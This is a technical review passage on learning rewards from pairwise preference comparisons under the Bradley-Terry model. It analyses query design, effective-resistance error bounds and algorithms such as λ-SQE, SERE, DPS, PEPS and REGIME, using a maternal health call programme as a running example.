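Work on experimental design reaches a similar result using D-optimality, a criterion that minimizes the joint uncertainty about all the rewards. Kahle, Röttger and Schwabe (2019), in *The semi-algebraic geometry of optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model*, prove that if a D-optimal design uses only N − 1 pairs, those pairs form a chain, so with four or more options they never form a hub. They also show that a chain is D-optimal exactly when, for any two options, the variance from one direct answer is at least as large as the variance along the chain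 with one answer per edge. With evenly spaced rewards, this condition gives the same threshold of 1.06.

*Optimal designs for discrete choice models via graph Laplacians* (Röttger, Kahle and Schwabe, 2022) reports simulations in which comparing all pairs equally became less efficient as the rewards spread out, and the best design used fewer and fewer pairs. But in the paper's two real data sets, comparing all pairs equally would have been more efficient than the comparisons that were made.

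A good chain is hard to build in practice because it has to follow the order of the rewards, which the comparisons are supposed to find. A chain in the wrong order puts very unequal options next to each other and loses its advantage. Kahle and colleagues suggest running a screening experiment first to get rough estimates. Without one, spreading the answers over many pairs is safer, since it is never the worst design in the table.

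### A rare pair has one weak link

A rarely visited pair is a node with few answers on its edges. Suppose every other reward is known exactly, and the judge has compared "mother A, low engagement, call" with other calls only four times. In the electrical picture, the other 299 calls merge into a single node because there is no resistance between them. Each of the four answers adds at most 1/4 to the conductance (the reciprocal of the resistance) between mother A's call and that node. The total conductance is at most 1, so the variance is at least 1 and the standard error is at least about 1.0 in log-odds.

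Better knowledge of the other rewards cannot lower this limit, which is 2/√n for a pair with n comparisons of its own. The limit is 0.4 with 25 comparisons and 0.2 with 100. With four comparisons and a standard error of 1.0, a 95% interval around a difference of zero runs from −2 to 2, or from 0.12 to 0.88 as a preference probability. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the probability must already be between 0.27 and 0.73, so four comparisons add very little. An agent can reduce its errors by capping its estimate to the known range, but then most of the information comes from that range.

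Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, prove a related result for networks in which the judge compares each pair at most once. Suppose each comparison counts as one unit of conductance. If the network is well connected, the effective resistance between two options is close to 1/d_i + 1/d_j, where d_i and d_j are their numbers of comparisons. When probabilities are near one half, the variance of the estimated score difference is about four times this resistance. For an option with four comparisons and another with 100, the variance is about 4 × (1/4 + 1/100) = 1.04, nearly all of it due to the option with four comparisons.

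With inference, mother A's call doesn't have to be compared directly with the reference pair, but it should be compared with calls that have similar rewards. If its four comparisons are with calls whose rewards differ from its own by 2, the standard error rises from 1.0 to 1.5.

The programme can also collect more answers per visit. On a day with ten calls, the judge could compare mother A with all nine others, and 12 such days would yield more than 100 answers. If mother A gets a call one day in 20, this takes about eight months, compared with five and a half years at one answer per visit. But this assumes the answers are independent. If the judge misreads how mother A responded that day, all nine answers may be wrong together, and they then provide little more information than one.

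### Missing links and one-sided records

If no path connects two options, the effective resistance between them is infinite. Suppose two clinics each compare only their own mothers. Adding 10 to every reward at one clinic leaves all the preference probabilities within both clinics unchanged. Differences within each clinic can still be estimated, but no number of answers is enough to estimate how the clinics compare. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) assumes a connected graph for this reason. A state-action pair that the agent has never tried is also disconnected from the others, so its reward can't be estimated relative to theirs.

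A finite estimate requires more than a connected graph. If mother A has lost all four of her comparisons, lowering her reward always makes the answers more probable, so the maximum-likelihood estimate diverges to minus infinity. L. R. Ford published the exact condition in 1957. For every way of dividing the options into two groups, the judge must have preferred an option in the first group to one in the second at least once, and the reverse at least once. A single option that has won or lost every comparison violates the condition, and so does a group that has never beaten anything outside it.

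Rare pairs often have one-sided records. If two options are equally good, four answers all favor the same option one time in eight. If their rewards differ by 1, this happens 29% of the time. With ten rare pairs of equally good options, each compared four times, the chance that at least one pair has a one-sided record is about three in four.

If an option lost every comparison, the error is confined to its own estimate. As that estimate falls, the option's comparisons stop influencing the other estimates, which converge to the values they would have had without it. Estimating each edge separately is more fragile. Chen notes that methods that first compute the log-odds of every edge fail if all the answers on any one edge favor the same option, whereas maximum likelihood can combine a win on one edge with a loss on another.

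The answers are still useful when the estimate is infinite. If mother A's chance of beating a certain call were above 0.53, she would lose to it four times in a row less than 5% of the time. The programme can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that her reward is at most 0.11 above that of the other call, though it can't set a corresponding lower limit. If the other call is well below the ones the programme makes, the upper limit is enough to leave her off the list.

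### Guarantees for pairs nobody has compared

The variance formula is an approximation for large numbers of answers. Proofs have to show when it holds, and whether it holds for all pairs or only for those the judge has compared.

Early results described the network as a whole. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) examined which pairs to compare when the number of answers is fixed, and found that the error depends on the graph Laplacian. Later work often used the spectral gap, the Laplacian's second-smallest eigenvalue, which is close to zero when the network is nearly split in two. A bound based only on the spectral gap is the same for every pair, however well connected the two options are.

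Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019), in *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, bound the error using effective resistance. They assume a connected graph with the same number of answers, k, on every edge, and fit the rewards to the observed log-odds by least squares. For large k, their error is at most of order b√(Ω_max/k), ignoring logarithmic factors, where Ω_max is the largest effective resistance when every edge has unit resistance, and b is e^R for a reward range R. They also prove a minimax lower bound. For any method, some set of rewards leads to an error of at least order √(Ω_avg/k), where Ω_avg is the average effective resistance. The two bounds differ in their dependence on b, and the paper leaves closing that gap as an open problem.

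Their overall error measure uses the exponentials of the rewards, so a bad estimate for a low-reward option hardly affects it. An intermediate step of the proof is more useful for rare pairs. It bounds the error for each pair of options separately, whether or not the judge has compared them. The bound is proportional to the square root of the resistance between the two options.

But k, the number of answers per edge, has to be large. For a chain of 300 options at 95% confidence, the condition requires about 23,000 answers per edge if the unspecified constants are set to 1. In the paper's simulations, the predicted scaling appeared even for small k. The assumption that every edge has the same number of answers is a more serious limitation, because it excludes the case of a rare pair connected through one edge with few answers.

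Chen allows any number of answers on each edge and uses maximum likelihood. The theorem limits reward differences only between options the judge has compared, so it covers a long chain whose ends differ greatly in reward. For compared pairs, the error is at most a multiple of the square root of the effective resistance, with a logarithmic factor. For pairs never compared, the bound is half of this term plus a remainder. If every edge has the same number of answers, the main term is inversely proportional to the square root of that number and the remainder to the number itself, so with enough answers a missing comparison matters only through its effect on the resistance. The theorem's main condition keeps the remainder small for compared pairs but not for the others, where it can dominate if answers are few.

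Chen also studies networks with locality, in which the judge can compare only options that are close together, as when an agent rarely reaches two distant states in the same run. Suppose N options lie on a line and each is compared with its r nearest neighbours on each side. If r is at least about √N, or about 17 for 300 options, distant options are almost as easy to compare as neighbours. This is because the network then behaves like a series of blocks with about r² edges between consecutive blocks, so crossing many blocks adds little resistance. The proof again requires many answers, about 23,000 per edge in this example if neighbouring rewards differ by up to 1 and the constants are 1. Chen attributes this to loose steps in the proof.

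Han and colleagues remove the extra condition on the remainder. They assume that the reward range stays bounded as the number of options grows, and that the spectral gap grows faster than (ln N)². Maximum likelihood then gives a finite estimate with high probability, and a single bound holds for all pairs at once, whether or not they were compared. The bound has a term for the effective resistance between the two options and a remainder that depends on the spectral gap. Under a stronger condition, they show that the error for any pair chosen in advance approaches a normal distribution whose variance is the effective resistance. This justifies ordinary confidence intervals even for pairs that were never compared.

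One rare pair can invalidate these guarantees for the whole network. The spectral gap can't be much larger than the total weight of the least-compared option's edges, which is at most 1 for an option with four comparisons. For 300 options, (ln N)² is about 32, so every option would need well over 100 comparisons for the guarantees to hold. This problem is partly due to the form of the theorem. If the rare option has been compared with only one other, removing it leaves the remaining estimates unchanged, and the theorem can then be applied to the rest.

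However, the remainder can matter. Han and colleagues give a case where two options are never compared with each other, but each is compared L times with every one of N − 2 intermediaries. The better option wins two thirds of its comparisons and the other wins one third. As the number of intermediaries grows, the effective resistance falls towards zero, but the estimated difference keeps a bias of about 3/(4L). With 2,046 intermediaries and 50 comparisons per edge, the random error is about 0.009 and the bias is about 0.015. Many paths with few comparisons per edge therefore can't fully replace a few paths with many comparisons per edge.

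Their simulations also show how much larger the error can be for the worst pair than for a typical one. In a random network of 2,048 options with about 34 comparisons each, the largest error over all pairs averaged 4.08, although the true rewards spanned only about 3. With 16,384 options and about 96 comparisons each, it still averaged 2.31.

A more realistic test used the record of men's professional tennis from 1980 to 2024, with 1,076 players and 124,005 matches. Only 11% of possible pairs had ever played each other. Han and colleagues kept the schedule but simulated the results from the Bradley-Terry model, so the test evaluates the inference, not whether the model fits tennis. For nine selected pairs, four of which had never played each other, the 95% intervals contained the true difference in 93.6% to 96.4% of the runs. The spectral gap was only about 2, while (ln N)² is about 49, so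 the intervals were accurate far outside the conditions that the theorem suggests. However, the researchers had first removed players with fewer than 20 matches and those whose results violated Ford's condition.

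## The smallest set of queries that determines every reward

Drago and colleagues (ICML 2026) look for the fewest queries that reach a given accuracy, whereas the designs above fix the number of answers and compare how accurate the results are. They want a reward that is right for every state-action pair, including those the agent seldom visits.

In their setting, a trajectory has H steps, called stages, and the reward of a state-action pair can differ from stage to stage. With S states and A actions, there are SA pairs at each stage and HSA rewards in all. The smallest environment in their simulations has three states, three actions and five stages, so it has nine pairs per stage, 45 rewards and 9⁵ = 59,049 possible trajectories. The judge compares whole trajectories, and a trajectory's value is the sum of its five rewards.

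Without this sum, the judge would have to see all 59,049 trajectories at least once. Real judgments probably follow the sum only roughly, and *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2025) bounds the resulting loss. If trajectory values lie between 0 and 1, the best policy under the fitted rewards loses at most twice the square root of the summed squared error over all trajectories. This bound is weak when there are many trajectories. If the fitted values are off by 0.05 on each of the 59,049, the bound is about 24, although no policy can lose more than 1. A standard argument based on the largest single error gives a bound of 0.1.

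### When a reward counts as recovered

A reward is compatible if it reproduces the judge's preference probability for every pair of trajectories. Under the Bradley-Terry model, compatible rewards differ only by a constant added at each stage. A set of queries is sufficient if every reward that fits the answers to those queries is compatible. A basis is a sufficient set with the fewest possible queries.

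The error is the Hausdorff distance between the set of compatible rewards and the set of rewards that fit the answers collected so far. This is the largest distance from any reward in either set to the nearest reward in the other, where the distance between two rewards is their largest difference at any pair and stage. An error on a pair that the agent visits once in a thousand runs therefore counts as much as an error of the same size on a pair it visits in every run.

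### A judge who never errs

Suppose the judge always picks the better trajectory. To compare two state-action pairs at one stage, the agent shows the judge two trajectories that are identical at all other stages. With nine pairs, there are 36 such comparisons per stage, or 180 over five stages. In general, H stages, S states and A actions give HSA(SA − 1)/2 comparisons. An agent that has to fix its queries in advance needs all of them. If it leaves one out, the two pairs may be adjacent in the judge's ranking, and then the agent can't infer from the other answers which is better.

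An agent that chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers can skip many of them. If A beats B and B beats C, those answers imply that A beats C. The agent must sort nine items at each stage. Nine items have 9! = 362,880 possible orders, and 18 two-way answers can distinguish only 2^18 = 262,144, so the agent needs at least 19 queries per stage, or 95 over five stages. In general, the number of queries needed grows at least as fast as HSA·log(SA). A sorting method that L. R. Ford and Selmer Johnson published in 1959 needs exactly 19 comparisons for nine items, so the agent can sort every stage with 95 queries.

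With several stages, however, sorting is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose A beats B at the first stage and C beats D at the second. The judge may prefer either "A, then D" or "B, then C", depending on whether the gap between A and B is larger than the gap between C and D. A compatible reward must match this preference too, so both 180 and 95 can be too few.

Drago and colleagues also prove that removing even one query from a minimal sufficient set can, in some environments, make the distance as large as the maximum reward, Rmax. Their proof takes two trajectories that are next to each other in the ranking and puts nearly all the reward on one of them. The remaining answers are equally consistent with nearly all the reward being on the other.

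The jump exists, but the proof overstates its size. Suppose two options have rewards between 0 and 1, and the judge would prefer the first. Without the judge's answer, the first could still have a reward of 0 and the second a reward of 1. The proof compares these rewards with 1 and 0, but the definition uses the nearest compatible reward, which puts both options at about one half, so the distance is Rmax/2. A learner that gives both options a reward of one half is likewise wrong by at most one half on each. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show more generally that a well-chosen reward can do better than an arbitrary one that fits the feedback, even if the chosen reward doesn't fit the feedback itself.

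Even a distance of zero doesn't mean that the agent knows the true reward, since noiseless answers reveal only the order of the trajectories. The 2025 paper shows why this matters for choosing a policy. Suppose three trajectories are worth either 4, 2 and 0 or 4, 2 and −2, so their order is the same in both cases. A policy that produces the best and middle trajectories equally often earns 3 on average in both cases. A policy that produces the best trajectory 80% of the time and the worst 20% of the time averages 3.2 in the first case and 2.8 in the second. The order alone therefore doesn't determine which policy is better.

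### Exact probabilities

If the judge reported exact probabilities, the earlier count of n − 1 queries for n options would apply at each stage, so the agent would need H(SA − 1) queries in total, or 40 over five stages. The agent could add and compare gaps from different stages, so the same 40 queries would also let it choose between "A, then D" and "B, then C".

The table shows the three counts for this environment and for the health programme's 300 calls, treated as options at a single stage.

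| Answers | Queries | 3 states, 3 actions, 5 stages | 300 calls, 1 stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noiseless, all queries fixed in advance | at least HSA(SA − 1)/2 | 180 | 44,850 |
| Noiseless, each query chosen after earlier answers | at least order HSA·log(SA) | 95 | 2,042 |
| Exact probabilities | H(SA − 1) | 40 | 299 |

Any eight comparisons that connect all nine pairs at a stage are enough. There are 9⁷, or about 4.8 million, ways to choose them, and all are equally good when the probabilities are exact.

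### Noisy answers and the query index

With a real judge, whose answers are noisy, the choice of queries starts to matter. Drago and colleagues concentrate on query chains, like the one that led from mother A to mother D. They rate a set of queries Q by its index,

V(Q) = min p(1 − p),

where the minimum is over the queries in Q and p is the preference probability of a query. The index belongs to the query whose errors grow the most in the conversion to log-odds, and it can't exceed 1/4.

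The best chain follows the order of the rewards. For rewards of 0, 1 and 2, it compares 0 with 1 and 1 with 2, and its index V is 0.197. A chain that compares 0 with 2 and 2 with 1 has an index of 0.105. The paper's bound on the number of answers scales with 1/V², so the second chain needs about 3.5 times as many. The most useful comparisons are therefore between close rewards. Drago and colleagues find this counterintuitive and suspect a limitation of the Bradley-Terry model. Mu, Hu and colleagues report in *CLARIFY* that people often struggle to label similar segments.

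The index is an incomplete guide to choosing queries, partly because it ignores the number of steps over which errors accumulate. When rewards are close together, a chain is less accurate than a hub or a comparison of all pairs with the same number of answers, even if the chain's index is nearly 1/4.

It also depends only on the worst query, which is a problem for rare pairs, because a pair may be rare precisely because the agent avoids a very bad action. Suppose eight rewards at a stage are close enough together for an index of 0.243, but the ninth is 4 below the lowest of them. Any set of queries that connects all nine must include one across this gap, so the index falls to 0.018 and the bound rises about 190-fold for all eight queries. By the variance formula for a single edge, however, only the query across the gap needs more answers than before, about 14 times as many as each of the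 others for equal accuracy.

### Searching for a good chain

Since the agent doesn't know the order of the rewards in advance, Drago and colleagues propose an algorithm called λ-SQE, short for successive query elimination, that searches for a nearly optimal chain at each stage separately. It starts with every possible comparison, 36 in the example, and works in rounds:

1. It puts each remaining query to the judge once and updates the share of answers for each option.
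2. It computes a confidence interval for each preference probability, and from this the highest and lowest plausible values of p(1 − p).
3. Using the lowest values, it removes queries from the comparison graph, worst first, but keeps any whose removal would split the graph. The queries that are left form a tree, and the tree's index is a pessimistic estimate of what the agent can achieve.
4. For each query outside this tree, it uses the highest values to build the best tree that includes the query. If even this optimistic index is below the pessimistic one, it drops the query for good.
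5. It stops when only SA − 1 queries remain, or when the best optimistic index is at most 1 + λ times the pessimistic one.

The parameter λ sets how much the agent may lose by stopping early. With λ = 0, the algorithm must identify the one best set. Drago and colleagues note that this can take arbitrarily long if some query is almost as good as those in the best set, so they accept a nearly optimal set.

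Exact ties are common. With rewards of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1, for example, every connected set has to bridge the gap of 0.8 below the highest reward, and this gap sets the index. Comparing 0 with 0.2 instead of 0 with 0.1 doesn't change the index, so either query will do. But the algorithm can never rule out either one, so it doesn't stop unless λ is above zero.

A second algorithm, SERE (successive elimination reward estimation), runs λ-SQE to choose the queries. It then repeats those queries many more times and converts the results into rewards, using one reference pair per stage.

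### Where the bound comes from

Up to logarithmic factors, SERE needs at most the order of

S⁴A⁴H / (ε²V²)

answers to bring the error below ε with high probability, if V is the index of the best chain and λ is of order ε/(SA). An agent that knew the best chain from the beginning would have a bound of the same order.

Errors add up along the chain, which can multiply their overall size by about 2SA/π. The proof also allows for all SA − 1 log-odds being as wrong as the worst one, which contributes another factor of √(SA − 1). The number of answers grows with the square of the required precision, so halving ε takes four times as many answers, and the two error factors together mean that each query needs about S³A³ answers. Multiplying by the SA − 1 queries per stage raises the power to four, and the H stages contribute the factor H. The factor 1/V² comes from converting probabilities into log-odds.

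The variance formula has 1/V instead. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which in effect gives every answer the largest possible variance, 1/4, even when one option nearly always wins. For an index of 0.138, this alone makes the bound about 1.8 times too large.

The rest of the proof is loose. With nine pairs per stage, an index of 0.243, ε = 1 and 95% confidence, it requires about 326,000 answers per query, or 13 million for all 40 queries. Yet if the rewards lie between 0 and 1, any guess in that range is already within 1 of the truth. With 326,000 answers per query, the standard error between the two ends of the chain would be about 0.01, far below the allowed error of 1. For the health programme's 300 calls, the factor S⁴A⁴ alone is 8.1 billion. The bound establishes that the number of answers grows polynomially with the size of the environment, but it is too loose to use for deciding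 how many a programme should collect.

### What the simulations found

Drago and colleagues tested their algorithms on random environments, with five runs per setting. They drew rewards uniformly between 0 and Rmax. The table gives the mean number of rounds before λ-SQE stopped in environments with three states and three actions, with 95% intervals.

| λ | Rmax = 1 | Rmax = 3 | Rmax = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
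| 0.1 | 4,300 ± 1,699 | 38,300 ± 40,016 | 191,250 ± 234,407 |
| 0.3 | 960 ± 198 | 4,928 ± 4,820 | 31,088 ± 53,745 |
| 0.5 | 590 ± 122 | 2,120 ± 1,853 | 12,870 ± 21,980 |
| 1.0 | 342 ± 59 | 900 ± 725 | 4,560 ± 7,653 |

Larger rewards leave larger gaps between neighbours, which lowers the index and makes it harder to estimate in relative terms. For Rmax = 5, the intervals are wider than the means, so five runs give little information about the typical number of rounds.

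Each round takes many answers because the algorithm puts every remaining query to the judge. With Rmax = 1 and λ = 1.0, the confidence intervals at the end are still too wide to rule out any of the 36 queries. If the table counts rounds per stage, as the algorithm does, 342 rounds require about 12,300 answers for one stage. At the three to five seconds per answer that Christiano and colleagues measured, this would take 10 to 17 hours. Even if only eight queries had remained from the start, the 191,250 rounds would require at least 1.5 million answers, or nearly 1,300 hours at three seconds each. These answers are used only to select the chain, before SERE begins its main round of estimation.

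Methods that aim only for a good policy can use far fewer queries. In a small goal-reaching task in *Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2022), a method with built-in assumptions about the reward needed 40 queries and a standard deep-learning method needed 96. These figures are not directly comparable to the number needed to determine every reward, since neither method had to learn the reward everywhere to a guaranteed accuracy.

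The search seems hardly worth running when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Even the worst chain then has an index of at least 0.197, so by the paper's bound it needs only about 1.5 times as many answers as the best one. Raising λ from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the rounds by 92%, and the search still found chains within 0.004 of the best index. Balancing two upper bounds gives a small λ in theory, but a large λ was clearly better in these simulations.

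SERE also discards useful information. After 342 rounds, the agent has 342 answers on each of the 36 comparisons. Fitting them all by maximum likelihood would already estimate every reward difference with a standard error of 0.05 to 0.06. SERE instead keeps eight of the comparisons and asks the judge for more answers on those.

Larger environments needed fewer rounds but not fewer answers. With seven states and seven actions, λ-SQE stopped after 300 rounds at Rmax = 1 and λ = 1.0, because 49 random rewards have smaller gaps between them than nine rewards in the same range. But with 49 rewards, a round starts with 1,176 queries per stage, so 300 rounds take about 350,000 answers.

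In a separate test, Drago and colleagues varied ε and computed the best policy for the learned reward. With three states, three actions and Rmax = 1, this policy earned 3.572 at ε = 7.5, compared with 3.576 for the optimal policy. A tolerance of 7.5 is larger than any possible error from guessing nine rewards between 0 and 1, so the result confirms that the prescribed number of answers is far higher than necessary.

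### Staging any trajectory at will

All of these counts hold only if the agent can put any state-action pair into any stage of a trajectory and leave the rest unchanged. This makes a rare pair as easy to compare as a common one. In the simulations, the environment's transition probabilities affect only the policy that the researchers compute at the end, not the collection of comparisons.

Without staging, a rare pair again requires many runs. Each round of λ-SQE with all 36 queries uses every pair eight times, which comes to 2,736 times in 342 rounds. If the agent reaches a certain pair at the right stage in one run out of 400, and each query needs a fresh run, reaching that pair 2,736 times takes about 1.1 million runs.

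Recordings would help, since the agent could show the same run to the judge many times. But the method needs two runs that match at the other four stages. If all 59,049 trajectories were equally likely, only one run in 6,561 would match a given run at those stages. With a robot's continuous movements, an exact match would practically never occur. Some matches are also impossible. If a mother's engagement can change by only one level a day, a record in which she is highly engaged every day can't have a match that differs only in a single day of low engagement.

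Outside simulators, staging is realistic where the judge can compare written descriptions of hypothetical cases. A health programme could use such descriptions to ask staff about a mother it has never called, but their answers would reflect what they expect a call to achieve.

Other work starts from what the agent can reach. In *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) have the agent collect varied trajectories before asking people to compare them, and they count runs and answers separately. Their guarantee concerns the value of the final policy, so rare states matter much less. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that a state the agent seldom reaches under any policy has little effect on a policy's value. If no policy reaches a state in more than one run in 1,000, and a run has five rewards of at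 most 1, the rewards from that state onwards add at most 0.005 to the expected total.

This argument doesn't help an agent that has to know the reward everywhere, because the Hausdorff distance counts an error at such a state in full. The agent has to reach the state often enough to show it to the judge. Since the rest of the run will rarely match another run, most answers will concern several reward differences at once.

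## Rewards of single actions from comparisons of whole trajectories

When two trajectories differ at several steps, the judge's answer depends on all the differences together. The credit assignment problem is to work out how much each state-action pair contributed to that answer.

Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe each trajectory by its visit counts, which are the number of times it contains each state-action pair. Subtracting the second trajectory's counts from the first's gives a vector x. If r is the vector of unknown rewards, the two totals differ by

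x · r = x₁r₁ + x₂r₂ + x₃r₃ + …

Under the Bradley-Terry model, this sum is the log-odds of preferring the first trajectory. Each comparison is therefore a noisy observation of one linear equation in r, and many comparisons give a system to solve for r.

### Two comparisons, two unknowns

Suppose staff at the health programme compare mothers' monthly records, each with four calls. A call can happen at low, middle or high engagement.

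| First record | Second record | Difference in counts (low, middle, high) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 low, 1 middle | 1 low, 2 middle, 1 high | 2, −1, −1 |
| 2 low, 2 middle | 1 low, 1 middle, 2 high | 1, 1, −2 |

The reference pair is a call at middle engagement, with reward 0. If staff prefer the first record with probability 0.82 in the top row and 0.77 in the bottom row, the log-odds are about 1.5 and 1.2. This gives 2r(low) − r(high) = 1.5 and r(low) − 2r(high) = 1.2, so r(low) = 0.6 and r(high) = −0.3.

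With 100 answers per row, the standard errors are 0.19 and 0.18. Asking 100 times directly about a low and a middle call would give a standard error of 0.21, so comparing whole records loses no precision here. Longer records can give much less precise estimates. If all the count differences were ten times as large, the log-odds in the top row would be 15. The judge would then pick the worse record only about once in three million comparisons, so the answers would reveal little beyond which record is better.

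In general, the precision depends on the matrix Σ p(1 − p) x xᵀ, summed over all answers. If every comparison involves only two state-action pairs, the matrix is the Laplacian of the comparison graph.

### Rewards that no answer can separate

Suppose that after a hospital stay, which is rare, the programme calls the mother on discharge and again a week later. If staff compare these mothers only with each other, each call occurs equally often on both sides of a comparison. The difference in counts is then zero for both calls, so any rewards for them fit the staff's answers.

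Comparing a mother who had a stay with one who didn't determines only the sum of the two calls' rewards, because the calls still always occur together. If the sum is 0.4, the rewards could be 0.2 and 0.2, or 2.0 and −1.6. More comparisons of the same kind can't separate the two rewards, but a record with only one of the calls could.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies such ambiguities with unlimited data. One source is potential shaping, which assigns a number to each state. Ignoring discounting, each step's reward rises by the number of the state it enters and falls by the number of the state it leaves. When these changes are summed over a trajectory, only the numbers of the first and last states remain. Moving reward from the second hospital call to the first is an example in which only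 the state of waiting for the second call has a nonzero number.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) explains that this kind of ambiguity doesn't matter for the policy, because noisy comparisons of all possible trajectories determine the difference between any two total rewards, which is enough to identify the optimal policy. This applies to the hospital calls if the second call always has to follow the first. If the programme could skip the second call but never has, nobody has compared the possible trajectories without it, so the comparisons don't determine whether skipping it would be better.

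### Dueling Posterior Sampling

Novoseller and colleagues' algorithm, DPS, can generate such missing records itself. It keeps a probability distribution over the rewards and another over the transition probabilities, and repeats four steps:

1. It draws two random sets of rewards and transition probabilities from these distributions.
2. It computes the best policy for each set.
3. It runs each policy once and asks the judge to compare the two trajectories.
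4. It updates both distributions.

For the rewards, it uses Bayesian linear regression. It codes each answer as y = ½ or −½, depending on which trajectory the judge preferred, and computes

M = λI + Σ x xᵀ and r̂ = M⁻¹ Σ y x,

where I is the identity matrix and λ is at least 1. The term λI pulls the estimates towards zero and makes the system solvable even if the comparisons leave some rewards open. DPS then draws rewards from a normal distribution with mean r̂ and covariance β²M⁻¹, where β sets how widely it explores.

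In the hospital example, the regression would split the credit equally between the two calls, about 0.2 each. That split is a guess, but the distribution over the difference between the two rewards stays wide. Some draws will therefore make the second call look harmful, and a policy that skips it will produce the record needed to estimate the two rewards separately.

The regression assumes that the preference probability is linear, ½ + x · r, with rewards rescaled to fit. This is close to the Bradley-Terry model only for small differences. If the two models have the same slope at zero, a log-odds of 1.5 gives a probability of 0.875 under the linear model instead of 0.82, and a log-odds of 3 gives 1.25, which is not a valid probability.

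With S states and A actions, Novoseller and colleagues prove that the expected regret after T steps grows asymptotically no faster than

S√(2AT ln A).

The proof shows that the agent's squared expected loss in a round is eventually at most SA/2 times the information it gains about which policy is best. There are at most A^(Sh) policies for trajectories of h steps, so the total information is at most Sh ln A. The agent therefore can't keep losing much without finding the best policy.

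The supporting claim that the sampled rewards converge to the true rewards is too strong, because comparisons of equally long trajectories cannot determine the level of the rewards. A weaker claim about differences in reward between trajectories would be enough.

The bound is also asymptotic and loose. For six states and two actions, it is about 10√T. Under the linear model, the total rewards of two trajectories can differ by at most one half, so with 50-step trajectories the bound drops below the largest possible loss only after a million steps, or 10,000 comparisons.

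In simulations, DPS did much better than the bound suggests. It beat an earlier preference-based method in all three environments and was competitive with an algorithm that received the true rewards. In a river environment, where a small reward nearby draws the agent away from a large one upstream, most versions of DPS learned best with a moderately noisy judge, because near-perfect answers made it harder for the agent to leave the small reward.

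### Steering the agent to a chosen state

*Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) argues that the estimates in DPS may take time exponential in the trajectory length to converge. Its algorithm, PEPS, avoids dividing credit between steps. It picks a state, gives the agent an artificial reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 for everything else, and uses an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to learn how to get there. Because the agent knows this reward, learning to reach the state takes steps but no queries.

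Once the agent reaches the state, it tests an action much as Fürnkranz and colleagues do, by taking it and then following its current policy to the end. Without a simulator, the agent has to reach the state again before it can try a second action and have the judge compare the two outcomes. PEPS works backwards from the last stage, so when it compares two actions at one stage, it has already chosen the actions for later stages.

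The guarantee assumes that the judge favours the policy with the higher average reward, by a margin at least proportional to the difference. A judge who always picks the trajectory with the higher reward can violate this assumption. Suppose one policy earns 1 in a tenth of its runs and 0 otherwise, while another always earns 0.01. The first earns ten times as much on average, but this judge prefers its trajectory only 10% of the time. A judge who followed the Bradley-Terry model would prefer it 52% of the time, because the probability of each answer would depend on the size of the difference in reward as well as its direction.

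The table gives the bounds for finding a policy within ε of the best, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. H is the number of stages, and S is the total number of states over all stages.

| Version | Comparisons | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator that can start in any state | H²SA/ε² | H³SA/ε² |
| PEPS, same accuracy in every state | H²SA/ε² | H³S²A/ε³ + S⁴AH³/ε |
| PEPS, accuracy depends on how reachable a state is | HS²A/ε² | H²S²A/ε² + S⁴AH³/ε |

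Any algorithm needs at least about SA/ε² comparisons. Xu and colleagues present the two versions of PEPS as a trade-off between steps and comparisons, but the extra comparisons save relatively few steps unless ε is below about 1/S. With 20 states, two actions, five stages and ε = 0.1, the last version needs four times as many comparisons (400,000 instead of 100,000) but only a fifth fewer steps (400 million instead of 500 million).

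That version also allows larger errors in rare states. In this example, the permitted error is ten times as large in a state that the agent can reach in 1% of runs as in one it can always reach. This is sensible if the aim is a good policy, but it makes comparisons between actions in rare states less reliable. Steering can also be unacceptable outside a simulator. To study mothers at low engagement, the health programme might have to withhold calls until more of them lost interest.

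In tests on a small grid and on random environments with 20 states, with a budget of at most eight runs per state, PEPS found better policies than DPS. DPS was designed to limit losses during learning, not to return the best policy at the end.

### Exploring before asking

Zhan and colleagues' algorithm, REGIME, makes all its exploration decisions before it asks anything. It first learns the transition probabilities by exploring without rewards. From these it can predict the average visit counts of any policy, written φ(π). It then repeatedly picks the two policies π and π′ that maximise

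(φ(π) − φ(π′))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(π) − φ(π′)),

where Σ starts as λI and grows with each choice, like M in DPS. The expression is large when the two policies differ in a way that earlier choices did not cover. For the hospital calls, a policy that makes both calls and one that skips the second would be a good choice. Once the agent has run all the chosen policies, people compare the trajectories, and maximum likelihood turns the answers into rewards.

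Average counts are small for rare pairs, so the criterion gives them little weight. Suppose there are five stages and the agent must head for either a pair it can reach in every run or one it can reach in 1% of runs. With the smallest λ the theorem allows, it would head for the rare pair only after choosing the other about 200,000 times.

If d is the number of unknown rewards per stage, Zhan and colleagues need on the order of

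κ²d²/ε² answers and (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² pairs of trajectories,

leaving out H and logarithmic factors. The constant κ is 2 + exp(r_max) + exp(−r_max), where r_max is the largest total reward of a trajectory. (The paper prints 2r_max in the exponents, but its own definition gives r_max.) An earlier algorithm by Aldo Pacchiano and colleagues needs the larger number for answers as well, because it asks about every pair it collects.

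The saving is smaller than it looks when every state-action pair has its own unknown reward. Then d = SA, and the term REGIME removes is larger than the remaining term only if S exceeds κ². That requires more than 26 states for r_max = 1 and more than 22,000 for r_max = 5. The saving is clearer when a few shared features determine the rewards, because d is then much smaller.

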